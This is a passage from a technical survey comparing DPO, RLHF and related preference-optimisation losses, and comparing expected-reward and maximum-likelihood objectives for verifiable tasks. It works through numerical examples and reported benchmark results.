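How serious this is depends on the kind of error. Suppose the quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model adds independent errors of the same size, both normally distributed. On average, the response it ranks highest out of 25 scores 2.78 above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.39 above the mean. A perfect judge would pick a response averaging 1.97 above the mean. The reward model's score is therefore twice the true gain, but using it is still much better than choosing at random.

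Errors do more harm when they are concentrated in a few strange responses with very high scores, because a policy that trains for longer is more likely to find them. Swamy and colleagues' experiment gave the policy little opportunity to do so, because they sampled only once, with settings that favour each policy's most probable summaries, and then trained for a limited number of steps. Their results are therefore good evidence that a modest amount of online training helps, but weaker evidence about what happens when developers optimise the same reward model much harder.

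## Whether preference data determine the optimum

DPO shares its population optimum with RLHF only if the preference labels link all the responses a policy could give. Real datasets fall far short of this, and many contain only one labelled pair per prompt. When comparisons are missing, very different policies can have the same loss, and when every label for a pair prefers the same response, the loss may have no minimum.

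### What one comparison leaves open

For each labelled pair, DPO's loss depends on the policy only through log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), so adding the same number to both log-likelihoods leaves the loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this "likelihood underdetermination".

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and there are four possible responses. Annotators compare only the first two and prefer "Canberra" to "Canberra, I think" 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The table uses β = 1.

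| Response | True reward | π_ref | RLHF optimum | Another DPO minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.50 | 0.809 | 0.091 |
| Canberra, I think | 0 | 0.30 | 0.179 | 0.020 |
| Sydney | −2 | 0.15 | 0.012 | 0.839 |
| A string of nonsense | −4 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.050 |

In each of the last two columns, "Canberra" is 4.53 times as likely as "Canberra, I think", so both policies have the lowest possible DPO loss, 0.582, compared with 0.693 for the untrained policy. But the RLHF objective is 0.519 for the RLHF optimum, 0 for the untrained policy and −3.03 for the policy that usually answers "Sydney". Training can therefore minimize the DPO loss while making both labelled responses less likely and the model much worse.

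The minimiser that a real training run approaches depends on where the run starts and how the network generalises. Guo and colleagues expect the labelled responses to lose probability. Supervised training has already made these responses far more likely than meaningless text, so their probability can drop a lot, and once the gap between the preferred and rejected responses is large, the loss has almost no gradient to raise their probability again.

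### How much the data must cover

The labels determine the whole policy if a chain of comparisons connects every pair of responses. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition, a connected comparison graph, to extend a result about pairs to whole policies. Three well-chosen comparisons would be enough for the example above. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses, so in practice the network has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them.

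*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares how much data coverage offline methods and RLHF need. An offline method such as DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover the responses of every policy in the class. RLHF needs only local coverage, meaning the responses of policies within a limited KL divergence of π_ref, because it computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples. This keeps the policy in the region where the reward model has training data.

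In the Australian example, a reward model limited to scores between 0 and 1 might wrongly give "Sydney" and the nonsense string a score of 1. At β = 1, the RLHF optimum would still give these two responses a combined probability of only 0.25, but some minimisers of DPO's loss give them more than 0.99. Song and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which uses DPO's loss on the labelled pairs and a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples.

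Conditions other than coverage also matter. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-Based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses DPO and related losses without using the formula for the RLHF optimum, and studies how the learned policy depends on the policy that generated the data, the policy used to normalise log-likelihoods, and the shape of the loss. Shape matters because where the loss is flat, a large error in the fitted reward gap raises it only slightly. Near its minimum, the logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 for an evenly split pair but only 0.0066 for a pair with a reward gap of 5. If training ends 0.001 above the minimum, the error in the fitted reward gap is about 0.09 for the even pair and 0.55 for the other. The error bound that Yang and colleagues prove for one of their own methods likewise grows as the smallest curvature in the dataset shrinks.

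### A stronger penalty for poorly covered responses

Even a response that appears in the data may appear too rarely for a reliable estimate of its reward, and a small β magnifies the error. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to guard against such errors. They add a chi-squared divergence to it:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ_y π_ref · (π/π_ref − 1)².

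Let z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). With the KL penalty alone, the optimum satisfies r = β log z + c, where c is a constant for each prompt. With both penalties weighted by β, differentiating the objective gives

r = β(z + log z) + c.

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, as it does in DPO, so the resulting method, χPO, is DPO with log z replaced by z + log z.

Adding the chi-squared term greatly limits how much the policy can raise the probability of unusual responses. At β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 2 above the constant becomes 485 million times as likely as under the reference policy with the KL penalty alone, but only about 17 times as likely with the chi-squared term. The term also keeps the policy closer to the reference when the reward is right. In the running example, the optimal probabilities of responses A, B and C at β = 1 are 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, compared with 0.28,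 0.38 and 0.34 for RLHF, and the expected reward is 0.74 instead of 1.06.

In return, Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires much less coverage than DPO's. With a suitable β, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward of the trained policy falls short of a comparison policy's by at most order

√( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of available policies and C is the average of π/π_ref over the comparison policy's own responses. The data need to cover only this one policy. In the running example, C is 1.78 for the RLHF optimum and 10 for the policy that always answers C, so the same guarantee takes 5.6 times as many pairs for the latter. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from π_ref, bounded rewards and realisability, and its constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

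The assumption about sampling is essential because χPO's loss still constrains only the responses that annotators compare. If no annotator ever sees "Sydney", the loss alone cannot rule out a policy that usually outputs it.

### Labels that all point the same way

More coverage would not solve another problem, which arises when every label for a pair favours the same response. Let h be the log-likelihood ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss for such a pair is

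log( 1 + exp(−βh) ),

which keeps falling towards zero as h grows. A loss of 0.01 requires h = 4.6 at β = 1 and h = 46 at β = 0.1, so β changes how far the policy must move to reach a given loss but never sets a stopping point. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that this is the normal situation in datasets with one label per pair. The minimisers are then completely independent of π_ref for every β, although β is supposed to control how close the policy stays to it.

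An unrestricted reward model fitted to the same labels would have the same defect, because its reward gap would also grow without limit. RLHF avoids the problem only if something else, such as early stopping, keeps the reward model's scores finite. DPO also benefits from early stopping, and Hu and colleagues attribute the dependence on π_ref that DPO retains in practice to such constraints on training.

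Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish a single label from a unanimous preference. An infinite ratio is optimal if everyone prefers a response, but if one person happened to prefer it, the remedy is to collect more labels. Similar prompts with opposite labels can partly serve as repeated labels for one prompt, since a network that generalises between them cannot fit every label perfectly.

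*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Guo and colleagues, 2023) changes the loss instead. Its method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), keeps the KL penalty but uses as its reward q(y), the probability that y is preferred to a response drawn from μ, the distribution that generated the data. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot be infinite, and the method does not require the Bradley–Terry model. The loss follows in four steps.

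1. Write h(y,y′) for the log-likelihood ratio of y minus that of y′. By the formula for the RLHF optimum, the best policy has h(y,y′) = (q(y) − q(y′))/β.
2. To find this policy, minimise the average squared difference between the two sides over pairs drawn independently from μ.
3. Since q is unknown, replace q(y) − q(y′) with a label I, which is 1 if the annotator prefers y and 0 otherwise. This changes the loss only by a constant. If g is the log-likelihood ratio of a single response, so that h = g(y) − g(y′), the averages of h · I and h · (q(y) − q(y′)) both equal 2E[gq] − E[g].
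4. Each labelled pair counts in both orders, with a target of 1/β in one order and 0 in the other. Averaging the two squared errors and completing the square leaves (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant.

The IPO loss is therefore

L_IPO = E[ ( h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2β) )² ].

For a pair whose labels all agree, IPO's loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β), which is 0.5 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1. More generally, if a share s of annotators prefers the first response and the pair is considered alone, the optimal h is (2s − 1)/(2β) for IPO and log(s/(1 − s))/β for DPO.

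| Share preferring the first response | βh under DPO | βh under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

IPO restores the influence of β and π_ref, but its target differs from RLHF's. In the running example with equally common pairs and β = 1, its optimum is 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, so it moves much less towards C than RLHF does. It also barely distinguishes a 90% preference from a unanimous one. Because the loss depends only on h, IPO does not constrain the probabilities of responses that nobody compared.

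IPO scores lower than DPO in two comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Hu and colleagues report length-controlled win rates of 13.3% for IPO and 16.7% for DPO with Llama-3-8B Base. Yang and colleagues report 20.4% for IPO and 25.1% for DPO with the Instruct version. IPO's finite optimum may matter little when training stops long before the reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses become extreme.

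### What happens to likelihoods in training

Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of preference-tuned models, which is the share of pairs where the model gives the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. Most models scored below 60% on samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets. They also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would achieve, using a dataset that records how annotators' votes were divided. For each pair, they multiplied the reference policy's odds by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β, which gives the odds under the shared optimum of DPO and RLHF.

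The table gives ranking accuracies on that dataset, AlpacaFarm. The ideal figures are medians over a range of values of β.

| Model | Total log-likelihood: actual | Ideal | Average per token: actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

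The models are several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Length explains part of the low scores, because chosen responses tend to be longer and so have a lower total log-likelihood. But accuracy is only slightly above chance even when log-likelihood is averaged per token. Chen, Malladi and colleagues attribute the low scores to DPO's objective, which they find rarely corrects a ranking that the reference policy gets wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 2 Chat was trained with RLHF and does no better.

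This example shows why rankings rarely change. Suppose π_ref gives the rejected response a log-likelihood 20 higher than the chosen one, a modest difference for long texts. When h reaches 10 at β = 0.1, the implicit reward implies that people prefer the chosen response 73.1% of the time. If this is the true rate, the pair has reached its optimum, yet the policy still gives the rejected response a log-likelihood 10 higher. Low ranking accuracy therefore does not prove that training has failed. Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and they report that it rises with the win rate only while the model remains close to π_ref.

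A fall in the likelihood of chosen responses can do more damage, depending on where the probability goes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall likelihood displacement. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raises the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful responses.

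They trace the effect to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations. A model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its current internal state and a vector for that token. Suppose the vectors are (0, −1) for "No", (−0.5, −1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (0.5, 0). This changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in the proportions 0, −0.25 and 0.5, so "Yes" gains most even though it is in neither response.

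| Token | Before | After a large step |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 0.73 |

At β = 1, this step reduces the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.313 for a pair in which "No" was chosen. Real training also changes the token vectors, which weakens the effect, but the example shows how a model can reach a minimiser like the "Sydney" policy. Razin, Malladi and colleagues found that removing the pairs with the most similar representations largely prevented the drop in refusals. This changes the data rather than the loss, and the model can no longer learn anything from the removed pairs.

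### Losses that fix the missing likelihoods

A comparison of "Canberra" with "Canberra, I think" can't establish that "Sydney" has a reward of −2, whichever loss is used. If nobody has judged a response and the network can't generalise to it, a method can only provide a sensible default, which is usually to leave the response near its reference probability.

Guo and colleagues derive their version from DPO itself. Let d be the difference between two implicit rewards and s the share of annotators who prefer the first response. The expected DPO loss for the pair is

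−s · log σ(d) − (1 − s) · log σ(−d) = −(s − ½) · d + KL(½‖σ(d)) + log 2,

where the KL term compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability σ(d). The first term on the right rewards a gap in the direction that people prefer. The KL term pulls the gap back towards zero and does not depend on the labels at all, so training can apply it to responses that nobody has labelled. Guo and colleagues prove that if it applies to all pairs of responses and an optimum exists, the optimum multiplies the probability of every unlabelled response by the same constant. Labelled responses that win more often than they lose gain relative to the unlabelled ones, and those that lose more often fall behind them.

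This term cannot be computed for every possible text, so their method, proximalised preference optimisation (PRO), treats all unlabelled responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. For pairwise data, one version amounts to DPO with extra pairs in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response. These ties keep the optimum finite even when all the real labels agree.

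Hu and colleagues start from a different target. They define the optimal policy as the one proportional to exp(r), the same target as in Dumoulin and colleagues' reference-free method. Their compositional loss (EXPO, for explicit preference optimisation) is

E[ −log σ( log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ) ] + λ · KL(π_ref‖π).

The KL term amounts to supervised training on samples from π_ref. It needs no preference labels and fixes the absolute likelihoods. The table below gives the optima for the Australian example with β = 1. PRO gives the labelled responses, as a group, the same weight as the hyper response.

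| Method | Canberra | Canberra, I think | Sydney | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| PRO | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.19 for both together | |
| Compositional EXPO, λ = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Both methods rule out the policy that usually answers "Sydney", but they don't reach the RLHF optimum because they use no information about the last two rewards. Because of its ties, PRO also learns a smaller gap between the labelled responses, 0.47 instead of 1.

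PRO does not determine how probability is divided among the texts in the hyper response. Guo and colleagues consider this acceptable because the hyper response's total probability is fixed and most unlabelled texts start out extremely unlikely. This is reassuring when the possible answers form a short list. In open-ended text, however, the two labelled responses together may have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so the hyper response contains almost everything the model could write, and fixing its total does little to control the quality of the output. PRO still pulls each labelled response towards its own reference likelihood, which should prevent both from falling together.

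The experiments suggest this is useful. Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on 170,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. With DPO at β = 0.1, responses became much longer during training and the win rate fell substantially, while both stayed steady with PRO. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and chose the best β for each method.

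| Benchmark | DPO | PRO with pairs | PRO with good/bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 18.4% | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, ordinary win rate | 19.8% | 19.6% | 21.5% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 19.2 | 29.0 | 30.1 |
| ARC (science questions) | 61.8 | 61.3 | 59.8 |

The clearest improvement is on IFEval. A further test used only 1% of the good responses in the Anthropic data. With the default weight on the KL term, the win rate was 5.6%, and the model produced repetitive, meaningless text. Increasing the weight sevenfold raised the win rate to 57.2%, higher than the 53.4% from the full dataset. When labels are scarce, the default for unlabelled responses evidently matters a great deal.

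Hu and colleagues also object that DPO and IPO change a policy that is already optimal. If π_ref equals the target, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO at β = 1 squares and rescales them, giving 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. EXPO leaves the probabilities unchanged. Hu and colleagues prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO, cannot improve a policy on prompts where it is poor without making it worse on prompts where it already matches the target. But RLHF makes the same change, so the objection applies to the RLHF optimum itself rather than to DPO's ability to reach it.

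A second EXPO loss fits the policy's relative probabilities for the two responses to a weighted average of people's preferences and the reference policy's probabilities. If the reference policy has a weight of λ = 0.2 and gives the two responses equal probability, a unanimous preference leads to a probability of 0.9 rather than 1, so one-sided labels no longer cause divergence. But this loss depends only on the ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l), so it constrains unlabelled responses no more than DPO does. This is the version that Hu and colleagues tested on AlpacaEval 2, where its length-controlled win rate was 20.3%, against 16.7% for DPO, and its ordinary win rate was almost the same as DPO's. Because this version doesn't fix the absolute likelihoods, fixing them cannot be the cause of the improvement.

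Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, dispense with the reference policy and add terms for each symptom:

- The log-likelihood of the chosen response enters directly, as in supervised training, so training cannot lower it without cost.
- Tokens of the rejected response incur a penalty if they become too unlikely. With the published settings, the penalty is about 0.04 for a token with probability 0.9 and 21 for one with probability 0.01, before a weight of 0.1.
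- A margin term pushes the two responses apart and becomes exactly zero once the difference between their log-likelihoods reaches 1.5.

With this margin, a chosen response needs to be only 4.5 times as likely as the rejected one, whether 60% or all of the annotators prefer it. After that, the remaining terms raise the likelihood of both, so the optimum is closer to imitation with a safeguard than to the RLHF optimum. Afanasyev and Iov trained Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, and report better results than DPO and SimPO on two conversation benchmarks. SLIME has eight settings, while their DPO baseline ran with a single β, so part of the advantage may come from tuning.

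### When the RLHF optimum prefers the worse response

Yang and colleagues make a more fundamental claim, that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. In their notation, δ_π = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). For a reward gap Δr, the RLHF optimum satisfies

δ_π* = δ_ref + Δr/β.

If the reference policy favours the worse response strongly enough, δ_π* is negative. Yang and colleagues say that the two methods then have "fundamentally different objectives".

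In the smallest example, the better of two responses has a reference probability of 0.1 and the worse has 0.9. The reward gap is 1 and β = 1. Then δ_ref = −2.197 and δ_π* = −1.197, so the condition fails. RLHF multiplies the better response's odds of 1/9 by e, which raises its probability to 0.232. Since 73.1% of labels favour the better response, the DPO loss is lowest when h = 1, which also multiplies the odds by e and gives the same probability.

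The two population optima are therefore identical even though the condition fails. Raising the probability of the better response to 0.5, so that the worse one is no longer more likely, would increase the expected DPO loss from 0.582 to 0.696, slightly above its value before training.

The proof reaches a different conclusion because it considers only labels that favour the better response. Yang and colleagues start at the RLHF optimum, increase δ slightly and show that the loss on such a label falls. But under the Bradley–Terry model people sometimes choose the other response, and at the optimum the gradients from the two kinds of label cancel on average. The proof's inequality also doesn't depend on the condition having failed. The same step would therefore imply that DPO and RLHF differ even when π_ref ranks the responses correctly, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

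With one-sided labels, DPO's gap grows without limit, and this is the optimum that Yang and colleagues describe in their appendix. But this happens for every reference policy, good or bad, and also for RLHF if an unrestricted reward model is fitted to the same labels. In the appendix, Yang and colleagues also accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of δ_π*, and that RLHF can favor the worse response. They describe this outcome as an optimal trade-off in RLHF but as a pathology in DPO.

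They do show, as does the fruit example from Xiao, Li and colleagues, that the shared optimum can rank the worse response first even with a perfect reward. In the two-response example, β must be below 0.455 for the better response to rank first, and at β = 0.1 its probability is 0.9996. To make the better response more likely than the worse one, developers must choose a smaller β, improve the reference policy or change the objective.

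Their argument from gradients concerns training rather than the optimum. DPO weights each labelled pair by σ(−βh), which falls as the policy makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy may therefore improve on π_ref but slow down before it ranks the pair correctly. In the two-response example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 by the time the responses are equally likely. For long responses it can fall much further. With δ_ref = −47, about one standard deviation in their data, and β = 0.1, the weight is 0.009 when the responses are equally likely. The gradient never vanishes, so "trapped" is too strong, but a single pass through the data may well end before the policy ranks the pair correctly.

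Yang and colleagues tested their condition with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a preference dataset at β = 0.1 and found that it failed for 45.5% of pairs. This figure is hard to interpret because the reward scores are probably not on the scale that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The average of Δr/β was 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of only 0.02, and under that model people would prefer the better response just 50.5% of the time. If the scales do differ, the 45.5% mostly reflects how often the reference policy gave the chosen response a lower total likelihood than the rejected one.

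Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a margin from βh before applying the logistic function:

γ · ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ).

1/π_ref is extremely large for a whole response of ordinary length, so the published setting of γ = 0.25 makes sense only if the code uses probabilities averaged per token. The margin would then be γ times the sum of the two reference perplexities.

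Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough γ makes every chosen response at least as likely as the rejected one. In the two-response example, their formula requires γ = 0.108. But the proof adds the margin directly to the fitted gap, and the resulting gap does not minimize the loss when some labels are reversed. With 26.9% of labels reversed, the optimum at this γ gives the better response a probability of 0.41, so the worse one still ranks first.

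CPO did better than DPO in the experiments, most clearly when the reference policy was poor. Yang and colleagues made poor reference policies by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They trained each with DPO or CPO on the remaining pairs and compared length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
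|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

With the ordinary reference policy and a different judge, the difference was small on AlpacaEval 2 (26.6% against 25.1%) and larger on Arena-Hard (32.6% against 28.9%). Yang and colleagues also tried DPO with every negative δ_ref replaced by zero, which directly removes the reference policy's wrong rankings. This variant's win rate was 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. CPO's advantage must therefore come from more than correcting the sign of δ_ref.

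The results are good evidence that DPO depends heavily on its reference policy and that a margin can help when that policy is bad. They do not show that RLHF would have avoided the problem, because none of the experiments ran RLHF from the same spoiled reference policies. At the same β and with accurate rewards, RLHF's optimum would have had the same wrong rankings.

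## Likelihood and expected reward on tasks with known answers

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem or run code against tests. Training on such tasks needs no preference labels and no model of how people choose, because a response gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Developers can still choose between maximising expected reward and maximising likelihood, which here means the probability of being right.

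For a given prompt, let p be the probability that a response sampled from the policy is right, summed over all the responses that reach a right answer. The expected reward is p, so ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the arithmetic mean of p over prompts. Maximum likelihood maximises the average of log p, which is equivalent to maximising the geometric mean of p. A policy that solves two prompts with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an arithmetic mean of 0.5 and a geometric mean of 0.3. A policy that solves each with probability 0.45 is worse by the arithmetic mean but better by the geometric mean.

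### Expected reward as a first-order approximation

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that likelihood is the principled objective for such tasks, and that developers use expected reward only because they cannot differentiate through the sampling of text. Its argument starts from a standard series:

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

Each (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Minimising the first term alone is the same as maximising p, so ordinary reinforcement learning keeps that term and drops the rest. At p = 0.5, the first term is 0.5 out of a total of 0.693. At p = 0.01, it is 0.99 out of 4.605, so the first term is a much worse approximation of the total for hard prompts.

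The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. The objectives in the table differ only in the weight that multiplies the gradient of p. MaxRL, the paper's method, keeps the first T terms of the series for log p, which gives a weight of (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p. The GRPO row gives the weight in the limit of many samples.

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
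| MaxRL, T = 16 | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| MaxRL, T = 128 | 72.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Likelihood | 100 | 2 | 1.0 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |

The gradient of p is small for hard prompts. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of success, the gradient is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at p = 0.01 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. The gradient of expected reward is therefore about 25 times larger on the prompt that the model already solves half the time. The gradient of log-likelihood is 1 − p, which is 0.99 and 0.5 for the same prompts, so it is larger on the harder one.

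### Dividing by the number of successes

MaxRL needs only a small change to ordinary training. Suppose the policy produces N responses to a prompt and K of them are right. The ordinary gradient estimate sums the gradients of the log-probabilities of the K right responses and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead, and makes no update if K is 0.

This works because the gradient of log p is the average gradient over correct responses only, so the estimate has the right average when at least one response is correct. That happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so on average the estimate equals the gradient of log p multiplied by this probability. This product is the gradient of the first N terms of the series.

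Extra samples reduce noise in both ordinary training and MaxRL, but they change the objective only in MaxRL, bringing it closer to likelihood. The version used in practice subtracts a baseline to reduce noise, and skips prompts with no successes, which lowers the number of terms from N to N − 1.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports four sets of experiments.

- In image classification on ImageNet, the likelihood can be computed exactly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed exact maximum-likelihood training, while ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress from its low initial success rate.
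- A network with 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes from a set of a million. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than RLOO, a standard way of maximising expected reward, with 128. MaxRL with 16 samples did better than GRPO with 128.
- A 360-million-parameter language model trained on GSM8K for 50 passes through the data. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly, overtook them at around 30 and reached a higher peak.
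- Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in single-attempt accuracy. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also beat both GRPO and the untrained model when a model had many attempts at each problem.

In the last experiment, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to find a right answer. This advantage for MaxRL depends on having a perfect checker to pick out the right answer from the samples. Such checkers exist for some mathematics and code but not for most tasks.

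The comparison with GRPO also doesn't isolate the effect of emphasizing hard prompts, because MaxRL puts more weight than GRPO on very hard prompts and less on very easy ones. With 16 samples, the average GRPO weights are about 3.7, 1.9 and 3.7 at the three success rates in the table, while the practical version of MaxRL has weights of 14.0, 2.0 and 1.0. The paper suggests that GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts may contribute to its loss of variety.

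### When the two optima agree

A policy that achieves the highest possible success probability on every prompt maximises both log-likelihood and expected reward, because the logarithm preserves order. A policy that solves every prompt with certainty is one example.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states without this condition that reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood have the same optimal policy. The proof is correct for a single prompt. With many prompts, however, the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average, and a policy may have to do worse on one prompt to do better on another.

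Suppose a policy can't distinguish two kinds of prompt, so it gives the same distribution of answers to both. The right answer is X for 70% of the prompts and Y for the other 30%. If the policy answers X with probability q and Y otherwise, its average success is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. Its average log-likelihood is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. The MaxRL objective lies between these two objectives.

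| Objective | Probability of X | Right in one attempt | Right at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1.00 | 70% | 70% |
| MaxRL, two terms | 1.00 | 70% | 70% |
| MaxRL, three terms | 0.88 | 65% | 92% |
| Likelihood | 0.70 | 58% | 99% |

The likelihood optimum matches the frequencies of the answers, just as preference matching reproduced the 70/30 split over fruit, and it has the same reduced success rate of 58%. It does much better over repeated attempts because it still gives the minority answer some of the time. Expected reward is by definition the right objective for the success rate when the policy gets one attempt and no policy can solve everything, but likelihood has the advantage when a program can check many attempts. This fits the finding that MaxRL's gains were clearest with many attempts, but it doesn't explain MaxRL's gains with one.

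With a KL penalty, maximising expected reward and maximising log p, the log-probability of success, have different optima even for a single prompt. Suppose the reference policy succeeds 1% of the time and β = 1. Maximising expected reward minus the penalty multiplies the odds of success by e, which raises the success probability to 2.7%. Maximising log p minus the same penalty multiplies the odds by exp(1/p), where p is the new success probability, and raises it to 27.6%. When p is small, log p increases much faster than p, so the optimum is further from the reference policy even though the penalty there is larger.

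### Objectives between and beyond the two

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) replaces the weight 1/p with p^(−γ), where p is the probability of success on a prompt. Setting γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives likelihood, and values above 1 put more weight on hard prompts than likelihood does. At γ = 0.5, the weight is 10 for p = 0.01 and about 1.4 for p = 0.5.

As with MaxRL, the estimate from N samples is unbiased for a truncated version of the objective. It multiplies the average gradient of the right responses by a factor that depends on K. If one response out of 32 is right, the factor is 0.03 for γ = 0, 1 for γ = 1 and 16.5 for γ = 2. Rare successes therefore dominate the update when γ is large. Zheng proves that the noise depends on the square of the factor, so a lucky guess can move the policy a long way.

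Zheng argues that likelihood is a useful reference point but not always the best target, and proposes choosing γ by the expected gain in a given metric per unit of update length, minus a penalty for noise. Ignoring noise, this criterion always favours γ = 0 for single-attempt accuracy, because a small step raises a metric fastest when it follows that metric's own gradient. Zheng also finds that noise grows with γ, so the penalty favours γ = 0 too. However, the criterion covers only a single step, while MaxRL's higher single-attempt accuracy came after long training, perhaps because prompts solved early supplied more right responses to learn from later. Zheng's analysis is theoretical and does not test this on trained models.

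### Reasoning as a latent variable

MaxRL needs a program to check each response. There may be no such program for a proof or an essay, but a dataset often has a reference answer. Several methods therefore sample a chain of reasoning z from the policy and reward it according to how likely it makes the reference answer a*. Developers run the model on its own reasoning followed by the reference answer and get the probability of each token in that answer, so they don't need to sample or check an answer.

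The probability of the reference answer is an average over all chains of reasoning:

π(a*|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) · π(a*|x,z).

The reasoning is a latent variable, meaning that the data contain the question and the answer but not the steps between them. For any distribution q over reasoning,

log π(a*|x) = log Σ_z q(z) · [ π(z|x) · π(a*|x,z) / q(z) ]

≥ E_q[ log π(a*|x,z) ] − KL( q(z) ‖ π(z|x) ).

As with the evidence lower bound for RLHF, the bound follows from Jensen's inequality, and the gap is the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Here the posterior is the distribution of reasoning given both the question and the answer. If q is the policy's own distribution of reasoning, the KL term in the bound is zero, and the bound equals the average log-probability of the reference answer.

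This average understates the true log-likelihood unless every chain makes the answer equally likely. Suppose the policy produces two chains equally often, and the reference answer has probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The answer's overall probability is 0.5, with logarithm −0.693. The average of the two logarithms is −1.204, which corresponds to a probability of 0.3, because the second chain lowers the average logarithm far more than it lowers the average probability.

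Tang and colleagues' method, JEPO (Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimisation), tightens the bound by sampling n chains and taking the logarithm of their average probability:

E[ log( (1/n) · Σ_i π(a*|x,z_i) ) ].

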